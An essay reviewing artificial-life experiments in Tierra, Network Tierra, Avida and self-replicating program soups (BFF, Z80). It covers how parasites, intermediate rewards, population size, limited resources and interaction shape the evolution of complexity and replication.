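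The ancestor's copy procedure ends with a "return" instruction, which sends the parasite's processor back to the parasite's code. In the hyper-parasite, the procedure ends with a jump into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop, so the processor stays there. The hyper-parasite also measures itself again after every reproduction, whereas the ancestor does so only once. When the parasite's processor runs this measuring code, it replaces the parasite's location and length in its registers with those of the hyper-parasite. From then on, it copies the hyper-parasite.

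Neither change would be enough on its own. With only the jump, the processor would go on copying the parasite, because its registers would still contain the parasite's location and length. With only the repeated measuring, the processor would return to the parasite's code before reaching the measuring step. The hyper-parasite doesn't need to detect foreign processors, because its own processor goes through the same steps and loses only a little time.

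### Groups and cheaters

Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left a community of close relatives. Creatures of 61 instructions that could reproduce only in groups then came to dominate. To measure itself again, such a creature jumps to a pattern that lies at the end of its genome instead of the beginning, so it can reproduce only if a similar creature lies just before it in memory. The search then finds the pattern in that neighbour's tail, and the processor runs past the end of the neighbour into the beginning of the original creature.

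The advantage seems to be a shorter genome. These creatures had cut their markers from four instructions to three, which leaves only eight patterns for all the addresses in the program. Sharing patterns with a neighbour lets them use some for two purposes.

This arrangement is vulnerable because the processor briefly runs through the boundary between two creatures. Cheaters only 27 instructions long evolved to sit at this boundary. When a processor passes through, the cheater's code loads its own location and length into the registers. It then sends the processor into the next social creature, past the self-measuring step that would have corrected those values. The sequence from the first parasites to the cheaters took about a billion instructions.

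### Adaptation to other organisms

Tierra's physical environment is nearly uniform, so adapting to it mostly means copying faster. But Ray attributes much of the evolution to creatures finding ways to exploit one another.

The results vary in how well they support this. The cheaters are the clearest case, because their method works only where processors pass between social creatures. The 51-instruction parasite is also convincing, since it could invade a particular host that similar genotypes could not. The 45-instruction parasite shows that the presence of hosts changes what selection favours, but it came from one lucky mutation, so selection didn't have to build it in steps.

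It is harder to tell why hyper-parasites measure themselves repeatedly. Measuring takes time but helps when parasites visit, so the more obvious explanation is that it evolved in response to parasites. It could also correct a creature's own registers after an instruction misfires, and the social creatures still did it after the parasites had gone. Testing whether repeated measuring evolves in a soup without parasites would help to separate the two explanations. Group reproduction depends on neighbours, but if Ray is right about its advantage, it is mainly an adaptation to the pressure for short code.

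That pressure came from a setting Ray chose. He studied the ecology in detail only in soups that favoured small creatures. If turns were proportional to size, a parasite would gain much less by leaving out its copying code.

These programs show little evidence of a mind. Memory is the only mind-like trait here that passes its test, and Ray wrote it into the ancestor. The ancestor stores its length in a register and uses it for every later copy, so wiping the register would change what it does. A hyper-parasite succeeds by overwriting this stored information. But the information concerns only the program itself, and any program that copies a block of code needs to keep track of its place.

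The creatures fail the other tests. None gets better at anything during its lifetime. Parasites evolved a way past resistant hosts over generations, without any individual learning one. The social creatures don't communicate either, since one creature's processor can run through a neighbour's last instructions without affecting what the neighbour does. A creature in Tierra can detect little about its neighbours beyond where a pattern occurs in their code, so these failures are weak evidence about what selection could produce in a richer world.

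### Shorter genomes and stasis

When the slicer favoured small creatures, genomes shrank. The smallest creature that could still copy itself had 22 instructions and needed 146 steps to reproduce, compared with the ancestor's 839. When Ray repeated the run with different random numbers, some populations stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, even in much longer runs, apparently because no small change would have improved them.

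A shorter program can still be more intricate. After 15 billion instructions, another run contained a 36-instruction creature that copied three instructions on each pass through its copy loop. This technique, called loop unrolling, saves time because the program checks its counter and jumps back less often. The creature needed six steps to copy each instruction, compared with ten for the ancestor.

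The same creature requested a block of 72 instructions, twice what it needed. In that run, the length of a creature's turn equalled the size of its block, a rule that should favor neither large nor small creatures. The empty half of the block doubled the processor time the creature got for its code.

In long runs with size-neutral selection, genomes stayed between 80 and 89 instructions long until 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions had been executed, then grew to between about 400 and 800 within another one or two million. Long stable periods alternated with chaotic ones, and in the most chaotic periods no creature produced offspring that were even its own size. Ray had not seen any of these communities go on to evolve much larger or smaller genomes.

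Longer genomes are not necessarily more complex. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* calculates the complexity of Tierran organisms. On one of its measures, the ancestor scores about 70, while a 397-instruction creature scores about 34, slightly less than the 45-instruction parasite. None of the 25 other organisms in its table scores higher than the ancestor on that measure.

Ray came to a similar view. In his short 2000 paper *Evolution of Complexity*, he wrote that Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". Before that, the community as a whole arguably becomes more complex, but individual creatures generally do not.

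### Network Tierra

Ray's next attempt, described in *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation* (1998), used a larger and more varied world. He tried to make natural selection favour specialisation in programs, using as his model the origin of multicellular life, when cells began to specialise as nerve, skin or blood.

About 150 computers in Japan, the United States and Europe ran linked copies of Tierra in the background. The creatures ran on spare processor time, which varied with what the computers' owners were doing. If someone touched the keyboard or mouse, Tierra paused on that machine for ten minutes. At random intervals, an "apocalypse" killed every creature on a machine, so lineages that never moved to another machine could not survive. Ray needed this rule because small, efficient programs that reproduced only locally would otherwise have had the advantage.

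The new ancestor ran several processors at once, which Ray calls cells. Two cells copied the genome, while eight sensory cells collected reports on the speed of different machines on the network and the number of creatures on each. The sensory cells compared the reports in pairs to find the machine with the most speed per creature, and the ancestor sent its offspring there. It kept the best report from one round for the next, so it could compare 15 machines in the time it took to copy its genome once.

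At first, selection removed the sensory cells, usually within a day. Ray describes a typical descendant that had 256 identical reproductive cells, used only 2.9% of its genome, and migrated more or less at random. But the sensory system had bugs. According to Blakeslee's news report, *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, the programmer Joseph Hart found them shortly before a new run began in November 1997. After the repairs, the sensory system survived indefinitely.

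This accidental comparison is the best evidence from Tierra that the benefits of gathering information can outweigh the extra work, even without a reward for it. Creatures had to copy and run the sensory code whether or not it worked, and they kept it only when it did. The repairs may have changed other things too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working sensory code, but the difference was large and consistent.

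Ray also found that some genes in the surviving creatures had duplicated, with one copy active in the reproductive cells and the other in the sensory cells, and that the copies then gradually diverged. The creatures evolved many ways of choosing a machine, which *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) describes as a diversity of foraging algorithms. By 2000, Ray had reported that the sensory tissue had split into two with different tasks, raising the number of cell types from two to three.

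The network ancestor's memory is more interesting than the original's because it stores a fact about the outside world, which the program uses to decide where its offspring will live. But Ray wrote that ability too. He says the experiment was about whether specialised cells could survive and perhaps diversify, not how they might arise. Survival pressure alone preserved and reshaped a useful sense but did not create one. The third cell type was new, but it came from dividing up work that the sensory cells already did.

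Ray's expectations also became more cautious. In *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, Ray (1995) presumed that evolution in computers could potentially lead to sentient and eventually intelligent beings. Five years later, Ray wrote that digital evolution had "a very limited record of accomplishments", with at most several thousand bits of genetic information in any evolving creature. Ray added that there was no evidence yet to show whether its potential was within several orders of magnitude of organic evolution's or ten orders of magnitude below it.

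## Avida: controlled experiments with rewarded tasks

Programs in the original Tierra could gain an advantage only by copying themselves more efficiently or by exploiting each other. In Avida, an experimenter can also give extra processor time to any program that completes a chosen calculation. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Researchers can run the same world dozens of times, change one reward, and count how often a complex ability evolves.

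### A grid of separate processors

Avida's organisms are self-copying programs like Tierra's, but they live on a grid whose edges wrap around. Each cell holds one organism and a simulated processor that runs that organism's code, so an organism can't use a neighbour's copying procedure as Tierra's parasites did. Organisms affect each other by competing for processor time and by placing offspring in nearby cells, which kills any organism already there.

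This arrangement slows the spread of a successful mutant, which has to cross the grid step by step because a birth in Avida affects only the surrounding cells. In Tierra, a birth can push out a creature anywhere in memory. Adami and Brown, in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, compared how long genotypes lasted in the two systems and found relatively more long-lived ones in Avida. They took this as a sign of greater diversity, and suspected that Tierra's populations get stuck because they become too uniform.

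The same paper introduced the rewards. Adami and Brown wanted programs that could add two numbers, so they gave 100 units of bonus processor time for a correct sum. They also gave 7 units for each instruction that read or wrote a number, and 30 for writing out the last number read. They wrote that these bonuses "create a fitness gradient that leads to the solution from many avenues". Avida's best-known experiment later tested how much such intermediate rewards matter.

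Selection in Avida therefore has what Bedau and Packard call an intrinsic part and an extrinsic part. As *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* notes, the intrinsic part is self-reproduction, and the researcher supplies the extrinsic part.

### Nine logic functions and their rewards

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded organisms for performing logic functions instead of addition. An organism reads strings of 32 bits and writes out another string. If all 32 bits of the output match the result of one of nine functions, the organism's processor speeds up by a fixed factor. An organism can earn the reward for each function only once in its life.

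The language has 26 instructions, and nand is the only one that performs a logic operation. The experimenters set the reward for each logic function at 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of nand operations that can produce it.

| Function | The output has a 1 wherever | nand operations | Speed multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NOT | the input has a 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
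| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | one chosen input is 1 or the other is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | one chosen input is 1 and the other is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | the inputs are the same | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply, so an organism that performs all nine functions has its energy multiplied by 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 8 × 8 × 16 × 16 × 32, which is 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million. The eight simpler functions alone give 2²⁰, or about a million. These factors are relative because the organisms share a limited supply of processor time. Once the whole population performs all nine functions, none has an advantage from them, but a newborn that loses EQU runs at 1/32 of its neighbours' speed.

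Organisms also get energy in proportion to the length of their genomes. This makes up for the extra copying a long genome needs, much like the size-neutral setting in Tierra.

A short example shows why the simpler functions might help with EQU. Take the inputs 1100 and 1010:

1. NAND of the two inputs gives 0111.
2. NAND of 1100 with 0111 gives 1011.
3. NAND of 1010 with 0111 gives 1101.
4. NAND of 1011 with 1101 gives 0110, which is XOR of the inputs.
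5. NAND of 0110 with itself reverses every bit and gives 1001, which is EQU.

A program that can already perform XOR and NOT has most of the parts it needs for EQU. It still needs instructions to move the intermediate results between registers and output the final one. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

### Fifty populations

Each population began as a grid filled with 3,600 identical copies of a handwritten ancestor. Of the ancestor's 50 instructions, 15 copied the genome and 35 were repeats of an instruction that did nothing. The ancestor could not perform any of the nine functions, and no single mutation could give it even the simplest one.

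When an organism copied itself, each instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into another. Each new genome also had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. For the ancestor, these rates averaged 0.225 mutations per birth. The runs lasted about 15,900 generations at the ancestor's pace.

EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In principle, 16 mutations to the ancestor would have been enough, but the actual lineages took between 51 and 721 steps, where a step is a birth at which the offspring's genome differed from its parent's. Populations can solve the problem in different ways, and the evolved programs relied on 17 to 43 instructions to perform EQU. The figure of 17 is an undercount, although it is lower than the handwritten program's total. The evolved genome contained some redundant code, so removing one instruction at a time did not reveal every part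 it used.

### One lineage, step by step

Avida records every birth, so Lenski and colleagues could trace one successful lineage back to the ancestor without gaps. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Thirteen of the helpful steps added a logic function that the parent lacked, and in six of these the offspring lost a simpler function while gaining a harder one.

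The first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions. The researchers replaced each one in turn with an instruction that does nothing, and the organism lost EQU in 35 cases. Twenty-two of those 35 instructions also served simpler functions. Eight of the 35 came from the ancestor and 27 had evolved, 26 of them before any organism in the lineage performed EQU. The last mutation completed a structure that had evolved mostly because selection favored other functions.

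At step 110, just before EQU appeared, a mutation destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genotype, but one of them produced the mutant that performed EQU. To test whether the harmful mutation contributed to EQU or survived only because a very good one happened to follow, the researchers reversed it in the first organism that performed EQU. The organism could no longer perform EQU, which showed that it needed both mutations.

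They found the same pattern in two more of the 23 populations. In *Evolution: The erratic path towards complexity*, Barton and Zuidema (2003) explain why it may be less common in nature. If a harmful mutation arises at rate μ₁ and reduces fitness by a fraction s, its carriers persist for about 1/s generations. During that time a rescuing mutation occurs at rate μ₂, so such pairs become established at a rate of roughly μ₁μ₂/s. At Avida's rate of 0.0025 per instruction, a mutation that halves fitness has about a 1 in 200 chance of being followed by a change at a given second site before its carriers die out. If mutations were a thousand times rarer, the chance would be 1 in 200,000. Barton and Zuidema note that most real organisms have low mutation rates at each site.

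Even in Avida, losing a function first does not seem to matter in general. In *The Evolution of Digital Communities Under Limited Resources*, Walker (2012) sterilised every mutant that lost a function without gaining another. EQU still evolved in 55 of 200 populations, compared with 67 of 200 when these mutants could reproduce, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Reversing a mutation also shows only whether the final organism depends on it. To test whether an event made a result more likely, researchers can restart evolution many times from saved points before and after the event and compare how often the result recurs. In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) used this method on evolving programs outside Avida and found that a population's chance of eventual success can rise without any rise in its fitness.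 Researchers who track only fitness can therefore miss the point at which a lineage became likely to succeed.

### Removing the intermediate rewards

Lenski and colleagues then changed the rewards and kept everything else the same. There are 36 ways to leave one or two of the eight simpler functions unrewarded, and they ran ten populations for each. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, or 34%, compared with 46% when every function had a reward. The difference was not statistically significant. EQU evolved at least once under all 36 conditions, so no single function or pair of functions was essential.

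EQU evolved in none of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU. These populations tested more genotypes than those with all nine rewards, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million, because their genomes stayed shorter and they reproduced faster. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of the ancestor's length, and without intermediate rewards nothing kept the useful parts of EQU in the population long enough to combine.

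EQU also needed its own reward. In 20 of the 23 original populations, the mutation that completed it would have lowered fitness if EQU had brought no energy, usually because it broke a simpler function, and selection would have removed it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that selection can build a complex function from simpler ones when both the simpler functions and the final one are rewarded, but not that survival pressure alone would do so.

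EQU is also a modest ability. An organism has to hold one string in a register while it reads the other, so it passes the minimal test for memory. Unlike the length stored by Tierra's ancestor, this string comes from outside the program. But the organism performs the same operation every time and learns nothing. Other Avida experiments test memory more directly. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) describes one in which organisms evolved a way to count steps.

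### Did the experimenters stack the deck?

Lenski and colleagues expected critics to say that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that organisms could build from simpler, useful ones. They replied that this "is precisely what evolutionary theory requires". Darwin argued that complex organs evolve from simpler structures that were already useful, often for something else, so he would have predicted that EQU would fail to evolve without useful intermediates.

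Ewert, Dembski and Marks take the objection further in *Evolutionary Synthesis of Nand Logic*. Dembski is a leading proponent of intelligent design, the view that some features of life require a designer. The three argue that the stepwise rewards build the experimenters' knowledge into the search, and that Avida does worse when steps are missing. They add that a simple search strategy with the same knowledge finds the target using far fewer instructions.

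The two sides mostly agree about what happens in Avida. The reply succeeds as a defence of Darwin. His theory doesn't require selection to find complex features without useful intermediates, and a slow search doesn't count against it, because nobody claims that evolution is the fastest method. The 36 conditions also showed that there were many alternative routes through the rewarded steps.

The objection is stronger against a claim that minds can evolve without rewards for particular tasks. Computing AND helps an Avida program copy itself only because a person chose to reward it. In nature, a patch of light-sensitive skin can help an animal before eyes have evolved, without anyone arranging a reward. Digital worlds may differ in whether they contain useful intermediate stages towards memory or learning, and we can't learn how often such stages occur on their own from an experiment that supplies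 them.

The size of the rewards also matters. Even the smallest one doubled an organism's speed. Nelson and Sanford report in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* that no new logic functions evolved when mutations changed fitness by about 0.075 or less. A world may therefore contain suitable intermediate stages that benefit organisms too little for selection to build on them.

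### Population size

In Adami and Brown's addition experiment, populations of 1,600 evolved the ability to add sooner than populations of 400, as we would expect if progress depends mainly on how many mutations arise in a population. LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, found a more complicated relationship over a wider range of sizes.

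The experiment used 100 populations at each size, all starting from a 15-instruction ancestor that had only the code it needed to copy itself. All nine logic functions were rewarded. After 250,000 generations, the surviving populations of 10 organisms had evolved a median of four functions. Populations of 1,000 and 10,000 evolved a median of one, and populations of intermediate size evolved a median of zero.

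The ancestor had no spare code, so its descendants needed longer genomes before they could perform any logic. About 80% of insertions killed the organism, and most of the rest were harmful. In a population of 10, chance influences which organisms leave descendants more than selection does, so slightly harmful insertions could spread, and later mutations sometimes turned the extra code into a rewarded function. Selection removed harmful insertions in large populations, but these produced so many mutants that a helpful insertion occasionally appeared. Medium-sized populations were large enough for selection to remove slightly harmful insertions, but produced too few mutants for helpful ones to be likely.

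Small populations had an advantage, but they often died out. Forty-seven of the 100 smallest populations went extinct, typically after their genomes had grown and accumulated harmful mutations, and the medians exclude them. The advantage also depended on the balance between insertions and deletions. Many bacteria have a bias towards deletion. When LaBar and Adami made deletions nine times as common as insertions, the advantage disappeared, and only the largest populations evolved a median above zero.

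These results add to the evidence from Polyworld, where randomly drifting populations ended up with more neural complexity than selected ones. Strong selection can remove the raw material for a complex ability before it becomes useful. In Avida, though, drift supplied only the extra code, and the rewards still determined which functions spread.

### Limited resources and diversity

In the 2003 experiment, a function brought the same reward however many organisms performed it, and populations tended to converge on one type that performed all the functions. Walker instead linked each function to its own pool of a resource, which refilled at a steady rate. Performing a function used up some of its resource, so the reward fell as more organisms performed it. Once many organisms were performing NAND, it might multiply an organism's speed by only 1.19 instead of 2, while the first organism to perform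 EQU still got the full factor of 32.

EQU evolved in 167 of 200 populations with limited resources, compared with 67 of 200 with unlimited resources. The limited populations were also much more diverse, because different types got their rewards from different functions. Diversity might help because having more kinds of genome in a population gives mutation more starting points for reaching EQU.

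To test this idea, Walker removed the reward for EQU and prevented it from spreading. The simulator checked each newborn separately, and if a mutation had produced EQU, recorded the event and substituted another mutation. (Such checks can go wrong. In another Avida experiment, organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when tested.) Mutations produced EQU a median of 28.6 times per 1,000 time units in populations with moderately limited resources, compared with 3.6 times in those with unlimited resources. The populations with moderately limited resources had ended up closer to EQU even though it earned them no reward.

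But diversity can't be the whole explanation. Diversity was highest when resources were even scarcer, yet mutations in that environment produced EQU only 2.9 times per 1,000 time units. Organisms there typically performed two functions each, compared with six in the moderately limited environment, so few had enough of the parts needed for EQU. When Walker capped the number of rewarded functions at three per organism, the moderately limited populations lost their lead over those with the scarcest resources.

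Limited resources also reduced the fitness lost by giving up old functions. Of the 167 mutations that first established EQU, 50 would have been neutral or harmful with unlimited resources, because they broke functions that would still have been valuable. Walker imitated this effect with unlimited resources by changing the rewards so that a harder function was always worth more than all the easier ones combined. EQU then evolved in 136 of 200 populations, about twice as many as before the change.

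In the test with EQU unrewarded, the eight simpler functions still had rewards, and Walker measured how often mutation produced EQU but not whether it would have lasted. The result shows only that an ecosystem of specialists can bring a population to the point where mutation produces an unrewarded ability, provided that the parts of that ability are useful.

### Parasites in place of a reward scale

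In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) came closer to testing survival pressure alone by removing the higher rewards for harder functions. An organism had to perform at least one of the nine functions to obtain the resource it needed to reproduce, and NOT worked as well as the harder EQU. The ancestor performed only NOT. The researchers added parasites to half the populations. A parasite could infect any host that shared a function with it, and then took 80% of the host's processor time.

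EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. Complexity rose slightly even without parasites, as a passive trend away from the ancestor's minimal level, and parasites added a driven trend toward greater complexity.

A host escapes its parasites by switching to a function they lack. Individual parasites came to perform four or five functions and could still infect hosts of earlier types, which prevented the endless cycling that Miconi warns of. Hosts could not escape by returning to an old function, so the remaining ways to escape were mostly harder functions.

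Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, a single host faced a single parasite in alternating rounds, so no diverse population of parasites could build up, and hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites. In the other, hosts faced parasites copied from an earlier run, which could not evolve in response. Host complexity rose but stayed well below the level reached with parasites that could evolve.

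The pressure towards complexity had a limit. When Zaman and colleagues also started populations with hosts that already performed EQU, average complexity fell, then levelled off at about the level reached by populations that started from NOT. The hosts also remained specialists, usually with one function each, because every additional function exposed them to more parasites. They could feed only by producing an output that matched one of the simulator's nine functions, so the experimenters had still decided which abilities could keep an organism alive.

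## Replicators that arise from random code

Tierra and Avida both start from a program that a person wrote to copy itself, and Avida's instruction set includes commands designed for self-copying. Natural selection can't begin until something reproduces, so these systems show how replicators evolve but not how the first one might arise. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started from random bytes instead, to see whether any program would begin to copy itself.

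### A soup of random programs

Their main simulation, which they call a primordial soup, holds 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The programs run in BFF, a modified version of a minimal language called Brainfuck. BFF has two heads, each pointing to a position in memory, and ten instructions. Four move the heads left or right, two add or subtract 1 at the first head's position, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and two mark the start and end of a loop. The other 246 byte values do nothing, so a random program contains only two or three working instructions on average.

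In each round, or epoch, the simulator pairs up programs at random, joins each pair end to end, and runs the result as a single 128-byte program for at most 8,192 steps. It then cuts the program in half and returns both halves to the soup. Code and data share the same memory, so a running program can rewrite itself or its partner. Random mutation also occasionally changes a byte.

The number of programs stays fixed and nobody scores them. Programs that write themselves over their partners become common, and those that don't are eventually overwritten. Survival pressure acts alone here in a stricter sense than in Tierra, because even the ability to reproduce has to arise inside the soup.

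One replicator from these runs uses a loop of three instructions. The second head moves one step left, the program copies the byte at the first head's position to the second head's position, and the first head moves one step right. The second head starts at position zero, so its first step left wraps it around to the far end of the partner, and the program is copied backwards from there. The reversed copy works as well as the original because the program is a palindrome.

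### How often replicators took over

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had no reliable way to recognise a single replicator among 131,072 programs, so they detected when copies had taken over by measuring how well the soup compressed. Random bytes barely compress, but a soup full of copies of one program compresses to almost nothing, even if that program contains many different byte values.

Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within about 16,000 epochs. The proportion was roughly the same without mutation, and about 50% when the researchers also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance. Mutation was therefore unnecessary, evidently because programs that rewrite each other produce enough variety on their own.

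The researchers also tested whether the replicators had been there from the start. They ran 1,000 new soups for only 128 epochs, and replicators took over in three. When they added one handwritten replicator to each soup, replicators took over in 22% of them, so 128 epochs is often long enough for a takeover. A lone replicator often fails because in half of its encounters the partner's code runs first and may destroy it. They concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other, and that random initial bytes and mutation play a minor part.

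This comparison favored interaction, which gave thousands of times as many chances for a replicator to appear as random sampling did. The random sample was the initial soup of 131,072 programs. If every program finds a partner in every epoch, a long run includes about a billion interactions, each of which can produce two new programs.

Measuring takeovers also misses any replicator that appears and then dies out. In one run, the researchers labelled every byte to trace its origin. The first replicator appeared around epoch 2,355, but it could not handle zeros, which end BFF's loops. Zeros then spread through the soup, and a different family of replicators eventually took over.

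### Finding a replicator and spreading it

Agüera y Arcas gave a more ambitious explanation in Nautilus' *In the Beginning, There Was Computation* (2024). In his account, some scraps of code copy other scraps and multiply long before any whole program can copy itself. Some scraps copy better together than apart, and a full replicator forms when they combine. He compared this to the symbiosis that gave complex cells their mitochondria, and considered symbiosis a far more important source of novelty than random mutation. In a talk released as Machine Learning Street Talk's *Evolution "Doesn't Need" Mutation* (2026), he added that it was enough to cancel about one interaction in a thousand to prevent the takeover, if those interactions were chosen because they extended long chains of earlier combinations.

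Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team from the same Google group and including Agüera y Arcas, tested both claims in *BFF*. By then they had a detector for individual replicators. It runs a program with a partner made of random noise, runs the resulting copy with fresh noise, and continues for five generations. It does this nine times and counts how many of the 64 byte positions still agree in at least three of the nine results. A program that scores 48 or more counts as a replicator.

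The soup took an average of 2.5 million interactions to produce its first replicator. Each interaction changes up to two programs, so that is up to 5 million programs tested. Knierim and colleagues then removed the interactions and relied on random changes alone. In one version they generated every program at random, and in another they kept a set of programs and randomly changed about one byte in 100 before each test. They also varied how often each byte value came up.

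| Source of new bytes | Programs tested per replicator, drawn from scratch | Programs tested per replicator, changing 1 byte in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All values equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| Same frequencies as the soup shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Half instructions, half other values | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| The same, with the value 64 grouped with the instructions | 94,000 | 990,000 |

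The value 64 helps because the two heads can then more easily start exactly one program length apart, so that each byte lands in the matching position in the partner.

With uniform random bytes, chance needed almost six times as many programs as the soup did. With well-chosen frequencies it needed only 94,000, or about a fiftieth as many. (Knierim and colleagues put this advantage at roughly 25 times, which seems to compare interactions with programs.)

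Drawing whole programs from scratch changes far more bytes than an interaction does, so the right-hand column is the fairer comparison. Each interaction in the soup changed between 1% and 2% of bytes. At 1%, uniform changes needed almost ninety times as many programs as the soup, and even changes with the soup's own byte frequencies needed nearly four times as many. Only the frequencies the researchers chose by hand needed fewer programs than the soup.

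Interaction is therefore a better search method than blind mutation, partly because it fills the soup with instructions. But random changes can beat it when the person making them knows which bytes are instructions, even without a theory of how fragments combine. Only the special treatment of 64 uses any knowledge of what a replicator has to do.

Knierim and colleagues also repeated the blocking experiment with their detector. They defined a merger as the copying of two or more neighbouring bytes that no program had previously copied together, and cancelled any interaction that built up too many layers of mergers. Replicators still appeared, and took only somewhat longer to do so even with a limit of two layers. When they banned copying, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting 1, replicators still appeared in 40% of runs within 50 million epochs.

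Blocking mergers did stop replicators from taking over, probably because a new replicator's first copy of itself often counts as a merger, and the rule then cancels it. The earlier result was correct about takeovers but did not show that replicators have to be assembled from smaller ones. Replicators need interaction to spread, because a program that never meets another has nothing to copy itself onto.

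### What makes replicators easy to find

Well-chosen frequencies also help outside BFF. In *From Entropy to Information*, Adami and LaBar (2015) searched for the word "origins" in random strings of seven letters, of which about 8 billion are possible. They didn't find it among a billion strings when every letter was equally likely, but they found it twice among a billion when they drew letters with the frequencies of English.

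They also searched a billion random Avida programs of 15 instructions, the length of the standard handwritten replicator, and found 58 replicators, or about one in 17 million. If the handwritten replicator were the only one of that length, a thousand processors that each tested a million programs per second would need about 50,000 years to find it. The difficulty of the search depends on how much information a replicator needs, which here was only about five instructions' worth. The other positions can hold almost any harmless instruction.

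C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested all 209 billion eight-instruction Avida programs in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*. Of these, 914 could replicate, and no shorter program could. All 914 contained the three Avida commands that reserve memory for an offspring, copy an instruction, and split the offspring off.

Replicators can be much less likely to arise in languages without such conveniences. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is not positive. The shortest replicator they could write in it was 60 bytes long. None arose in billions of executions, although one they added by hand often took over. They modified the language to shorten the handwritten replicator to 25 bytes, but still none arose. In a variant of the language Forth, by contrast, a single byte can copy itself into the partner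 program, and replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 epochs.

So how readily replication arises from random code depends heavily on what the designer has put into the language. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) makes the related point that replicators of this kind mainly copy a description of themselves, while the host system turns that description into a running program. A living cell has to build the machinery that reads its genes, whereas the host system supplies the processor that runs a BFF program.

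The kind of replicator that arises first can also affect which abilities evolve later. C G and colleagues found that the 914 replicators fall into two groups with different copying loops. They evolved ten populations from each replicator in the environment that rewards nine logic functions. Only one group evolved any of the functions, and its genomes also grew longer. In the other group, the loop jumps back by a distance stored in a register, so extra instructions may break it more easily. If something similar is true in other systems, the first replicator to take over could determine whether more complex behaviour can evolve.

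In the soups, programs become more elaborate after a takeover. Agüera y Arcas describes BFF programs with nested loops that run thousands of operations per interaction, though a couple of hundred would be enough to copy them. Some contain additional replicators that protect the host program against damage from mutation. These changes all concern copying. The programs receive no information except each other's bytes, and the soup contains no problem to solve other than copying.

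### Copying and arithmetic in 32 bytes

Cicala and colleagues added such a problem. Their programs are 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, a processor from 1976. They divided a grid of 524,288 programs into 32 niches, each with a different polynomial to calculate. Eighteen of the polynomials are linear, such as 2n, ten are quadratic, such as n² + n, and four are cubic.

Before a program may interact with another, the simulator tests it. It puts a number between 0 and 15 into register D, runs the program, and reads the answer from register E. It does this for three different numbers. Failing leaves a program with the 0.3 chance of interacting described earlier. For a program that gets all three right, the chance after the deduction for running time is

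p = 1 − 0.3 × k / 512,

where k is the average number of steps it ran for and 512 is the maximum. For a program that takes 100 steps, p is about 0.94.

The interaction itself works as in the BFF soup, so even a program that calculates perfectly spreads only if its own code copies it.

Early replicators in this kind of soup tend to be bulky. They load two bytes into a register and push them onto the stack, an area of memory that starts at the far end of the partner and grows backwards. The standard version repeats the same two bytes 16 times, which fills the whole program and leaves no room for arithmetic. Compact replicators can replicate with only four bytes of code by using a Z80 instruction called LDIR, which copies a whole block of memory. LDIR also copies the other 28 bytes, whatever they contain, so a program can accumulate new code there and pass it on.

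A need for space can explain why the polynomials sped up the shift from bulky to compact replicators, since a bulky replicator has no room for arithmetic. More frequent interaction can't explain it, because in the runs without tasks every program interacted with probability 1. When Cicala and colleagues disabled the LDIR instruction and two similar ones, populations still shifted to compact replicators, which copied one byte at a time in a loop, but this took much longer.

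The evolved arithmetic can be ingenious. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so programs multiply by repeated addition. In a larger experiment with 64 niches, one program calculated n⁶ + n² + n within its 32 bytes. Calculating each power separately would have taken more storage than it had. Instead, it used Horner's method, which evaluates the polynomial in the equivalent form n(1 + n(1 + n⁴)). This needs only one running total, which the program repeatedly multiplies by n, adding 1 at the right points. When the researchers changed a single byte by hand, the program calculated a polynomial of degree 14.

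The population solves problems over generations. An individual program calculates one polynomial, and its code has to change before it can calculate another.

### Stepping stones from other niches

In the standard version, a program usually interacts with a neighbour, but in 5% of cases its partner comes from anywhere on the grid. When Cicala and colleagues isolated the niches from each other, populations solved nothing beyond linear polynomials. When half of all partners came from anywhere, populations solved fewer of the harder polynomials than at 5%, perhaps because newcomers swamped local solutions before they could spread.

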